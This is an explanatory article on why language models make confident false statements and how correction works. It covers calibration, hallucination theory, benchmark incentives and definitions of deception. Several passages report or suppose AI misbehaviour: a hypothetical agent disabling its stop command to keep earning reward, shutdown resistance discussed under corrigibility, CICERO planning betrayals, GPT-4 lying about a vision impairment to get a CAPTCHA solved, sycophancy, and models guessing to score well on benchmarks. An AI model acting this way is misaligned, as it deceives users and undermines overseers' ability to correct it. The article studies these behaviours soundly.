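# Correcting a language model whose errors are confident but unintended

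## What "confident", "unintended" and "correctable" mean

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to continue text from very large amounts of it. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT run on these models. They sometimes produce plausible false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. A confident error is a false statement that a model makes with high probability, with high stated confidence, or in prose that shows no doubt. Developers try to make such errors rarer with human feedback. People judge the model's outputs, and further training makes the outputs they preferred more likely.

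Suppose a lawyer asks a model how long a tenant has to appeal under the Harbour Leases Act, a fictional statute. The model answers 60 days and puts its confidence at 95%. The Act allows 30 days, so a tenant who relies on the answer and files on day 45 loses the right to appeal.

The error is unintended in a narrow sense. Nothing suggests that the model produced "60" because a misled lawyer would serve some goal of the system. (Whether a language model can intend anything at all is a separate dispute.)

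### From probabilities to text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats the process on the longer text. Suppose that after "The appeal period is" the model gives the wrong number, "60", a probability of 0.45 and the right number, "30", a probability of 0.35, and spreads the remaining 0.20 over other tokens. In a hundred runs it would produce "60" about 45 times and "30" about 35 times. If the developers set the program to always take the most probable token, it outputs "60" in all hundred runs, and the user doesn't learn that "30" was nearly as probable.

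The probability of a whole answer *y* to a question *x* is the product of the probabilities of its *T* tokens, each computed from the question and the tokens before it:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If "days" follows "60" with probability 0.98, the answer "60 days" has a probability of 0.45 × 0.98, or 0.44. A long answer's probability is the product of many factors and so is tiny, which is why researchers often take the *T*-th root to compare answers of different lengths. For "60 days", this gives 0.66 instead of 0.44, even though the answer and the model are the same.

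Pretraining first sets these probabilities. The model processes a large body of text, and an optimisation procedure adjusts its parameters (the numbers inside it) to give higher probability to the tokens that actually come next. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe this as density estimation, which means fitting a probability distribution to data. Training minimises the average of −log *p̂*(*x*) over the training texts, where *p̂*(*x*) is the probability the model gives to text *x*. This formula doesn't measure whether a text is true, which is one cause of confident errors.

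A base model, which has only been pretrained, continues text and does not reliably answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and a treaty on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, gives only Bush's name and the dates of his two terms.

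Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is part of that further training. In Lambert's account, developers first train the base model on example dialogues so that it answers in a question-and-answer format. They then collect people's preferences between alternative answers and use them to train a reward model, which scores new answers in place of the raters. Finally, the language model generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and the optimisation procedure adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. Developers now combine RLHF with other kinds of post-training (all training after pretraining), such as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which is used for tasks like mathematics where a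 program can check the result.

The reward model scores answers by what raters preferred, and raters can prefer a false answer. Training changes the language model's probabilities to match those preferences, whether or not they are right. Correcting the 60-day error by training means moving probability from "60" to "30".

### Three things called confidence

In the example, "confidence" could mean the answer's probability, the stated confidence or the tone. The probability is 0.44, or 0.66 after the adjustment for length. The stated confidence is 95%. The tone is assertive, since the sentence has no "probably" and no advice to check the Act. The probabilities are split almost evenly between two periods, but the stated figure and the tone both convey near certainty.

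Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, make much the same division and warn that the signals are not interchangeable. Their third category, behaviour, covers refusals as well as hedging. They also point out that users see only the generated text, so the lawyer sees the 95% and the unhedged sentence but not the 0.44.

Real models show gaps of this kind. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested five small models, of roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters, on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test with ten options per question. The models answered 16% to 29% of the questions correctly. Their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above the token probability of the same answers. On four easier tests, stated confidence was mostly about as good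 a guide as token probability, or better. The mismatch was therefore largest on the test where the models made the most errors and users most needed a warning.

A model's wording and its numerical ratings can also express different levels of confidence. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, tested the model Qwen3-4B on short stories. In one, a pencil is in the red, the white or the blue box, but not in the white one, and the question is whether it is in the blue box. The evidence leaves two boxes open, so the model should express doubt. It expressed unwarranted certainty in 14% of such cases when it completed a sentence in words, in 27% when it had the option of "I don't know", and in 80% when it had to give a score from 1 to 5. This was one small model with its reasoning mode switched off, and the rates may well be lower in larger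 ones. Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, found only a weak relationship between the assertiveness of model-written explanations and internal certainty.

The probability a model assigns to an answer depends on the text before it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held each answer fixed and changed only that text. Across five open models and four sets of questions, the average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. A claim that a model "was 73% sure" therefore means little without the prompt.

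### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 80% of the days for which she forecast an 80% chance of rain, and likewise at every other level. Similarly, a calibrated language model is right on 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence. The table below uses invented data to show three models that give the same ten answers, seven of them correct, and differ only in the confidence they state.

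| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct? | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Model A | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Model B | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Model C | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Model A is calibrated because four of its five answers at 80% confidence are right, as are three of its five at 60%. Model B is overconfident by 25 percentage points. Model C is also calibrated, but it gives every answer 70% confidence, which doesn't help a reader find the three errors.

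The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Answers are grouped into bins by confidence, and the ECE is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by bin size. Models A and C score 0 and Model B scores 0.25. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better on both measures. The Brier score is 0.20 for Model A, 0.21 for Model C and 0.27 for Model B. Model A's is slightly lower than Model C's because Model A is more confident in the answers that are more likely to be right.

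Calibration is a property of a set of answers. A perfectly calibrated model is still wrong on one in twenty of the answers it gives with 95% confidence, and the 60-day answer could be one of those errors. Showing that the stated 95% is unreliable requires checking many answers given with that confidence.

Accuracy and calibration can also move in opposite directions. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of six openly available models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Post-training raised accuracy but worsened calibration in all six. For Qwen3 4B, accuracy rose from 67.7% to 73.0%, while the ECE, computed from token probabilities, rose from 0.04 to 0.24. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect calibration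 from standard pretraining, but finds none for models that have gone through reinforcement learning.

Little public information exists about how well calibrated the leading commercial models are. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in any of the nine recent technical reports and model cards they examined, including those for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Correctable and corrigible

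An error is correctable if feedback on it reliably makes that error and others like it rarer, without adding new ones. Suppose a reviewer marks the 60-day answer as wrong and the developers train on that judgement. The correction has to hold when a tenant words the question differently, and it should also fix related mistakes about the same Act. It must not make the model give 30 days for a different statute whose period really is 60. Whether an error is correctable therefore depends on the feedback and the training method as well as on the model.

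In AI safety, "corrigible" has a different meaning from "correctable". *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong, 2015) calls a system corrigible if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", even though a rational agent by default has an incentive to resist shutdown or changes to its preferences. The paper studies agents with a shutdown button. Such an agent should stop when someone presses the button, and should neither prevent nor cause the press. None of the proposals the paper examines meets all its requirements.

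According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), an agent in the Off-Switch Game allows intervention only if it is uncertain about its own objective and treats the human's action as evidence about that objective. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) addresses a problem that arises during training, when a partly learned goal often gives an agent a reason to avoid further changes to that goal. It proposes a method for turning nearly any goal into a version that accepts changes through designated channels.

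Corrigibility concerns whether a system resists correction, and correctability concerns whether the correction works. A system can have either property without the other.

The model in the running example may well be both corrigible and hard to correct. It does nothing to obstruct its developers, although it meets the 2015 definition easily if it has no incentive to resist. After an update it might still answer "30 days" to the lawyer's original question and "60 days" to a tenant's paraphrase. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) describes models whose internal states encoded the relevant knowledge almost perfectly, but intervening on those states while the models ran did not reliably correct the outputs. Mazzaccara and colleagues had partial success with a similar intervention, in which they amplified 20 internal features linked to uncertainty. This repaired 32 of 34 overconfident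 answers in words, but only 30 of 82 errors in the "I don't know" format and 1 of 241 in the numerical format. Neither study gives evidence that a model resisted correction.

Conversely, an agent can be easy to correct on facts without being corrigible. For example, a program that earns a reward for every appeal it files on time might disable its stop command because it can't file appeals once stopped. It would not be corrigible, but its factual error about the Harbour Leases Act may still be easy to correct, since using the right deadline would earn it more reward. Developers who saw only how readily it adopted the 30-day period could badly misjudge how it would respond to a change in its goal.

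### The correction loop

Correction by human feedback runs through five stages.

1. Detection: a user, a reviewer or an automated monitor singles out the 60-day answer as possibly wrong.
2. Judgement: a person or a grading program decides whether it is wrong, ideally against a reference answer, meaning a correct answer that someone has established independently (here, the text of the Act).
3. Training signal: the developers turn the judgement into something that training can use, such as a lower score for "60 days" than for "30 days".
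4. Update: the optimisation procedure changes the model's parameters so that "30 days" becomes more probable.
5. Check: testers repeat the question in old and new wordings, and put other questions to the model to see whether the update has caused new errors.

Confidence affects the loop from its first stage. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite research in which people tended to act on wrong answers that sounded confident and to double-check right answers that sounded hesitant. A lawyer who reads "60 days" with a stated confidence of 95% has little reason to check the Act, and if nobody else does either, the other four stages never begin.

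## How training produces confident false statements

Two phases of training shape the 60-day answer before any reviewer sees it. After pretraining, a model assigns substantial probability to false statements about facts that its training data rarely mention. Post-training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" in those cases, but the tests that developers use to compare models mostly reward guessing. This account comes from the 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) restates it in *Nature* and adds experiments. Three of the four authors work or have worked for OpenAI.

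Such errors are easy to produce. For the preprint, Kalai and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. In November 2025 they asked three chat assistants what "PGGB" stands for. Each made up a different name instead of giving the correct one, the Production Guild of Great Britain.

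### Generating text and classifying it

The argument begins with a reduction, a proof that one problem is at least as hard as another. In this case, generating valid text is at least as hard as classifying text as valid or invalid. Machine-learning theory has long explained why classifiers make mistakes, and the reduction extends those explanations to language models.

Kalai and colleagues start from a finite set of plausible texts, each of which is either valid or an error. "I don't know" counts as valid. They assume that the training data contain no errors, which favours the model, since real training text contains many. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability it assigns to the errors.

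They call the classification task Is-It-Valid. Half of the test items are valid texts, with the frequencies they have in the training distribution, and half are errors picked at random. The classifier must label each item as valid or as an error. Any language model can do this by a simple rule: if the model gives a text a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors, the label is "valid", and otherwise it is "error". Let err<sub>iiv</sub> be the share of items that this rule labels wrongly, and |*V*| the number of valid texts. The two error rates then satisfy

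$$\mathrm{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The inequality holds for every language model, but it sets a useful minimum only if the last two terms are small. The ratio |*V*|/|*E*| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. The term δ is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to texts above the threshold and the total probability that the training distribution gives to the same texts. A small δ is a weak form of calibration, because it involves a single threshold and no stated confidence. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because if δ were large, the optimiser could easily lower the training loss by multiplying the probabilities of all texts above the threshold by a common factor.

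The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. The first kind is an error above the threshold, which the rule labels valid. Each such error makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, but the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, so the model generates these errors at least twice as often as they occur in the test. The second kind is a valid text below the threshold, which the rule labels an error. A model with a small δ puts about as much total probability below the threshold as real text does. The model gives the valid texts there a total probability of at most |*V*|/|*E*|, since each has at most 1/|*E*|, and the rest falls on errors.

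If a person's birthday appears only in texts that are missing from the training data, a model has no information about it and gives each of the 365 possible dates a probability of 1/365. Of those dates, 364 are wrong, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date falls just below it, and the rule labels them all errors. These labels are correct for the wrong dates, which make up half of the test, and incorrect for the true date, which makes up the other half, so err<sub>iiv</sub> is 0.5. No date lies above the threshold, so δ is 0, and the minimum error rate is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

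A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, which is consistent with the inequality. It puts all its probability on a reply that, in this example, never appears in the texts about the person, so δ equals 1 and the minimum drops below zero. A model can therefore avoid these errors only by departing from the distribution of text that pretraining fits it to.

### Facts that appear only once

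The theory gives a more concrete minimum error rate for facts with no pattern behind them. Spelling and grammar follow regularities that recur throughout the data, but nobody can work out a person's birthday from other people's birthdays. Kalai and colleagues base this minimum on the singleton rate, the share of training statements whose fact appears nowhere else in the data. They argue that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong.

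The theory predicts errors about people whom the data never mention, so a model can make these errors even if it memorises facts from a single mention. The singleton rate estimates how often questions about these people will come up. The estimator goes back to Alan Turing. A birdwatcher who has logged 100 sightings, 20 of them of species she saw only once, should expect roughly one in five of her next sightings to be of a new species. Likewise, if a fifth of the birthday statements in the data concern people who appear once, roughly a fifth of further birthday questions from the same distribution will concern people who don't appear at all.

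The theorem assumes that each question has one correct answer, that these answers are random and independent of one another, and that questions come up as often in use as in the training data. Let *N* be the number of training statements, sr the singleton rate, and |*E*| now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. With a probability of at least 99%,

$$\mathrm{err} \;\geq\; \mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

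With a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates, 100 million birthday statements and a δ of zero, the second term subtracts 0.5 percentage points and the third subtracts 1.5, so the minimum error rate is about 18%. With one million statements the minimum is about 8%, and with 10,000 it falls below zero. The round figure of 20% is therefore roughly what the bound approaches as the data grow. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some training procedure comes close to the bound. With 100 million statements, it produces a calibrated model with an error rate of at most 20.1%.

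Capital cities appear many times in training data, so their singleton rate is close to zero and the bound predicts no errors. Models rarely get them wrong. The Harbour Leases Act fits the theorem less well than birthdays do. If only five appeal periods are plausible, four of them are wrong, and the term 2/|*E*| alone subtracts 50 percentage points from the bound. The answers are also not independent, because statutes resemble each other. A model without the text of the Act can still learn which periods are common in similar laws, and it may then split its probability between 60 and 30 days, as in the example. Its guess will be right more often than a guess about a birthday.

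Evidence from trained models is more limited than the theory. According to Kalai and colleagues, an empirical study by Miao and Kearns (2026) largely supports the predicted relationship between hallucination, singleton rate and calibration.

This limits what reviewers can achieve by correcting one fact at a time. If a reviewer supplies the 30-day period, the model still lacks knowledge of other obscure statutes, birthdays and town-meeting minutes. To correct errors that nobody has found yet, the developers would have to give the model a source to consult, such as the text of the Act, or use feedback to teach it to abstain when it has no good basis for an answer.

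### Errors on facts that the data repeat

The singleton bound is only a minimum, and models also make errors it does not predict. For example, invented references have been a prominent kind of hallucination, even though titles of books and articles tend to appear many times, on personal web pages, in CVs and in reference lists. Kalai and colleagues suggest that poor representation could be the cause, since a neural network is less reliable than a database of titles.

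Letter counting shows the same problem more clearly. Kalai and colleagues report in a preprint that DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten independent trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". Models receive the word as tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K, which hide the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and counted one D. Spelling out the word helped DeepSeek-R1 compute the answer, whereas more facts would not have helped DeepSeek-V3.

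For an older type of model, the limit is provable. A trigram model predicts each word from only the two words before it. Its predictions are therefore the same after "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", since both end in "out of". The first should continue with "her mind" and the second with "his mind", so the model must be wrong at least half the time over the two sentences.

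The preprint lists further causes. Base models can reproduce false statements from their training data, although post-training removes some of these errors, such as common misconceptions. Prompts may differ from anything in the training data. Some requests, such as decrypting a message, may need more computation than any system can carry out.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Xu and colleagues (2024), among others, have argued that language models will inevitably hallucinate. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues reply that this is true only of base models. Their counterexample is a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It can answer questions in the database, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and do calculations, such as 3 + 8. It replies "I don't know" to everything else.

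The program proves that a system can avoid hallucination, but it would make a poor assistant. Kalavasis and colleagues (2025) and Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), both cited in the preprint, found that for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data will either generate some invalid outputs or fail to cover the full range of valid ones. Hallucination is therefore avoidable, but the proof does not establish how many right answers a model would have to give up for each wrong one it avoids.

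### Why guessing survives post-training

Post-training methods such as RLHF reduce hallucination, but much of it remains. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to how developers grade models. Most benchmarks measure accuracy, giving one point for a correct answer and zero for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". The expected score of an answer is therefore its probability of being correct, so any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

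If a model guessed at random on 1,000 questions about birthdays it has no information on, it would earn about three points and give about 997 false dates. A model that abstained would give no false dates but score zero, so ranking by accuracy would put the guessing model ahead. In the running example, accuracy grading favours answering "60 days", which the model thinks has a 0.45 probability of being right, over admitting that it may well be wrong.

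Kalai and colleagues compare models to students who bluff in an exam, but their argument doesn't depend on the comparison. If developers keep whichever version of a model scores best, they will tend to keep versions that guess, whether or not the model internally represents its answers as guesses.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential benchmarks from four leaderboards and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has another language model rate replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions could still give an admission of ignorance 3 or 4 points, because it doesn't help the user, and a fair answer with factual errors 5 or 6. OpenAI's specification for its own models, by contrast, ranks giving no answer above giving a wrong one.

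Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and showed that accuracy alone is an incomplete measure of a model's performance. They tested both models with the question alone, then with an added instruction to make a best guess because only correct answers would count.

| Model and prompt | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
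| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

With the bare question, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but makes almost four times as many errors. With the instruction to guess, GPT-5-mini has the higher accuracy, so its lower score on the bare question came from abstaining and not from a lack of knowledge. GPT-5-mini answered about another 62% of the questions when told to guess, but its accuracy rose by only 6 points. Roughly nine in ten of the additional answers were therefore wrong, so abstaining had lost it few right answers.

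Another experiment tested whether accuracy scores would discourage a developer from adopting a simple safeguard. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, judged whether its answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. For GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from 44% to 14% of all questions and lowered accuracy from 49% to 42%. For Gemini 3 Pro, wrong answers fell from 28% to 10% or slightly less, and accuracy fell from 71% to 61%. Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 also made fewer errors and lost accuracy. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard for all four models. Kalai and colleagues propose stating penalties for errors in the test instructions, which is a question of how to design training signals.

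The diagnosis is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The proof describes what maximises a test score, and the review of benchmarks shows that the incentive is widespread. Neither measures how far accuracy scores shaped any particular model. GPT-5-mini is a partial counterexample, because its developers faced the same benchmarks but still released a model that declined to answer most SimpleQA questions. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state how much certainty they need, so tests with explicit penalties are less realistic in that respect. Their three categories (correct, wrong and abstaining) also leave out hedged answers such as "I would guess".

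### A signal that switches off refusal

Incentives may explain why developers end up with models that guess, but not what happens inside a model when it guesses. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues investigated this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. They approximated the model with a more readable replacement made of features, which are internal signals that tend to respond to a recognisable concept. They traced how features strengthen or suppress one another, then tested these connections by altering features in the original model.

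This model refuses by default. When a user asks a question, features associated with being unable to answer become active. If the question is about someone well known, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, "known entity" features suppress the refusal and the model answers. The name Michael Batkin was unfamiliar, so the model declined to say which sport he plays. When the researchers artificially activated the known-entity features, the model claimed that Batkin plays chess.

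The same thing can happen without any intervention. When the researchers asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. They suggest that his name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, although the model could not recall one of his papers. Familiarity with a person's name is a poor guide to whether the model can answer a specific question about them. A model could fail in the same way if its training data often mentioned the Harbour Leases Act but never its appeal period.

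This circuit connects the two parts of the account by Kalai and colleagues. Pretraining supplies plausible answers whether or not they are true, and a default refusal, presumably a product of post-training, suppresses them until another signal turns it off. Feedback could then reduce many errors at once by making that signal more selective. If feedback made the signal harder to trigger for every question, the model would also start to decline questions it can answer. The evidence covers only a handful of prompts in one model, and the replacement model reproduces the original imperfectly. It shows one way a hallucination can arise but doesn't establish how many arise that way. It also doesn't cover errors a model makes even though it encodes the right answer, which research on internal uncertainty addresses.

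### Accuracy and restraint in current models

Knowing more facts and declining to guess are different abilities, and current models vary widely in how they combine them. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, introduced a benchmark that measures both. According to the company's *AA-Omniscience* page, the original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, including law, health and software engineering. A language-model agent wrote the questions from academic and industry sources.

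The benchmark's net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining costs nothing. At the launch in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. A separate figure, the hallucination rate, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a correct one:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly correct} + \text{declined}}$$

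Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, had an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86%. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining 43% of questions that the model answered wrongly, rather than declining or answering only in part. GPT-5.5 therefore answered about 37% of all questions wrongly (0.86 × 43%) and declined or only partly answered the other 6%. When it gave an answer, it was right about six times in ten.

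That accuracy was the highest on the benchmark at the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 55% in a March 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis, but its hallucination rate was 50%, so it answered between 22% and 23% of the questions incorrectly. The two models differed by two points in accuracy and by more than 14 points in the share of questions they got wrong.

Newer models show an even wider gap. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 version that removed questions that had become too easy, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. The remaining values in the table are approximate and calculated from these. The GPT-5.5 row is not directly comparable with the other two because the question sets differ.

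| Model | Version | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly correct | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | original | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

Claude Fable 5.1 gives more correct answers than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also more than four times as many wrong ones. Gemini 4 Carbon may well be the safer choice for the lawyer in the running example, who could look up a missing period but would act on a wrong one.

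A low hallucination rate alone doesn't show that a model is useful, since a model can get one by declining to answer nearly every question. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate on v1.1, at 4%, but its net score is not among the top three, which implies that it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. On the original version, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. The rate also depends on how many questions a model answers correctly, because it is the share of wrong answers among the remaining questions. A model with 90% correct and 8% wrong answers has a rate of 80%, while one with 10% correct and 40% wrong has a rate of only 44%.

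Models, even those from the same developer, can differ considerably in how readily they guess when they don't know the answer. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to low hallucination rates and the positions of OpenAI and xAI mainly to accuracy. xAI's Grok 4 was the most accurate model. By April 2026, Artificial Analysis listed a later xAI model, Grok 4.20, with the lowest hallucination rate, 17%. These rankings don't show what the developers changed, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that capable models must guess.

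Models answer the benchmark's questions without tools, so it measures recall rather than how often an assistant with web search would mislead its users. Because a language model generated the questions, some reference answers may be wrong. Leaked questions are a smaller concern because Artificial Analysis found that, across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions correlated at 0.991 and differed by only 0.2 points on average.

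The benchmark also counts toward a general ranking, where it weakens the incentive that Kalai and colleagues describe. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives AA-Omniscience accuracy a weight of 10% in the company's overall index, and a low hallucination rate another 5%. With these weights, a guess with less than a one-in-three chance of being right lowers a model's expected index score.

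## What intent changes for correction, and what it does not

Pretraining and accuracy grading can produce confident errors without any intent on the model's part. A model with no motive to mislead may have no motive to resist correction either. Whether that makes its errors easy to correct depends on how much of the difficulty comes from resistance. It also depends on whether models can intend their falsehoods, which philosophers and AI researchers dispute.

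### Lies, bullshit and missing checks

In the essay *On Bullshit* (1986), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished lying from bullshit. A liar keeps track of the truth to lead people away from it, whereas a bullshitter pays no attention to it. Fisher (2024) gives the example of a visiting politician who says that the people make the town wonderful. He neither knows nor cares whether this is true, as long as he seems sincere.

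Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) apply the concept of bullshit to ChatGPT. As Fisher describes their view, bullshit is any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to its truth. They call it hard bullshit if the speaker intends to mislead the audience about their agenda, and soft bullshit otherwise. They take indifference to be simply the lack of an attitude towards the truth, so a program with no attitudes would automatically produce soft bullshit. It could produce hard bullshit only if it had intentions.

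*Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, a post on a Springer Nature community site, rejects the whole comparison. It argues that only an agent can be indifferent, and that calling a language model indifferent is like calling a mathematical function indifferent to its output. Fisher similarly worries that a model without intentions may not be saying anything, just as the wind doesn't say "shhh" when it whistles through the trees.

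Fisher keeps the concept of bullshitting but removes the mental states from it. She defines mindless bullshitting as answering a fact-seeking prompt "without having assessed that content for truth or falsity". Her definition depends on whether the system checks its answer against information that could confirm or refute it, rather than on the system's attitudes. Plain next-word generation includes no such check. A refusal that depends on whether a name is familiar, like the one researchers traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku, probably doesn't count as one either, because it responds to the name rather than the claim.

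Models can therefore bullshit, but they don't have to. In October 2023 Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time when John Major, a former British prime minister, fell in a pond. She knew of no such event, but ChatGPT described one and dated it to the summer of 1992. In November ChatGPT answered the same prompt by saying there was no record of the event. Other users could still get false accounts, so Fisher doesn't claim that OpenAI had fixed the problem. She uses the example to show what guardrails might do, such as comparing a draft with online sources before the user sees it, or passing a calculation to separate software.

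Her standard is deliberately low. The system only has to make some attempt at verification, even if its sources are poor and its answer is false. An assistant that looked up the Harbour Leases Act in an outdated edition and answered "60 days" would not be bullshitting, but the tenant would still miss the deadline.

The dispute over attitudes therefore matters less for correction than it first appears. The post that rejects Frankfurt's concept recommends retrieval systems and formal verification, much the same remedies as Fisher's. These remedies would connect the answer to evidence whether or not the model has a mind.

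### Deception defined by its effect

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, avoid the question of machine minds in another way, by defining deception as producing "outputs that systematically induce or maintain false beliefs in recipients". This definition covers both invented citations and deliberate attempts to fool an evaluator. They then place cases on a scale from behavioural to strategic deception, according to how far a goal explains them.

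Suppose a model tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model may lack accurate information and produce a plausible continuation. It may instead have access to negative evidence but agree with the user because raters rewarded agreement (sycophancy). Or it may be pursuing an objective that the user's false belief would serve, such as keeping the user engaged. The sentence is the same in every case, so a reader cannot tell from it alone which explanation is correct.

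Behavioural deception is a side effect of training, with no evidence that the model selected the output to advance an objective. Hallucination is the standard example. To place a case at the strategic end, Shi and colleagues require functional evidence of three things:

1. The system pursues an objective.
2. It represents that misleading the recipient would advance the objective.
3. It selects the misleading output for that reason.

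Suppose a landlords' association runs the assistant that tells tenants they have 60 days to appeal. The answer would be strategic if the system had the goal of reducing appeals, represented that tenants who believe they have 60 days will file too late, and chose "60" for that reason. The running example provides no evidence of any of these conditions. But Shi and colleagues list documented cases of strategic deception, including CICERO, a program that planned betrayals in the board game Diplomacy, and GPT-4, which falsely claimed to have a vision impairment to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA for it.

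Many cases lie between the two ends. A weak representation of a goal could influence an answer without amounting to a strategy, and Shi and colleagues classify cases by judging which explanation is best supported. The evidence for such judgements is still thin. Of the 50 benchmarks they surveyed, 76% test for deception of users, 16% for deception of evaluators and 6% for deception of developers or the training process. All 50 test for invented content, but only three touch on statements that are true but misleading.

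Other researchers define deception and lying more narrowly. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, exclude ordinary errors from deception, and Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, reserve lying for falsehoods that a model knowingly generates to achieve some other objective. The 60-day answer is therefore behavioural deception for Shi and colleagues but not deception for Asad and colleagues, so a reported rate of deception is hard to interpret without the definition used.

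### Truthfulness and honesty

*Truthful AI* (Evans and colleagues, 2021) draws a distinction more useful to a corrector, between a truthful system, which avoids stating falsehoods, and an honest one, which avoids stating what it does not believe. If "belief" means the answer that ranks highest in the model's internal estimates, a system can have either property without the other. The table applies both properties to a question about the Harbour Leases Act, where the right answer is 30 days.

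| Answer favoured internally | Answer given | Honest? | Truthful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 30 days | yes | yes |
| 60 days | 60 days | yes | no |
| 30 days | 60 days | no | no |
| 60 days | 30 days | no | yes |

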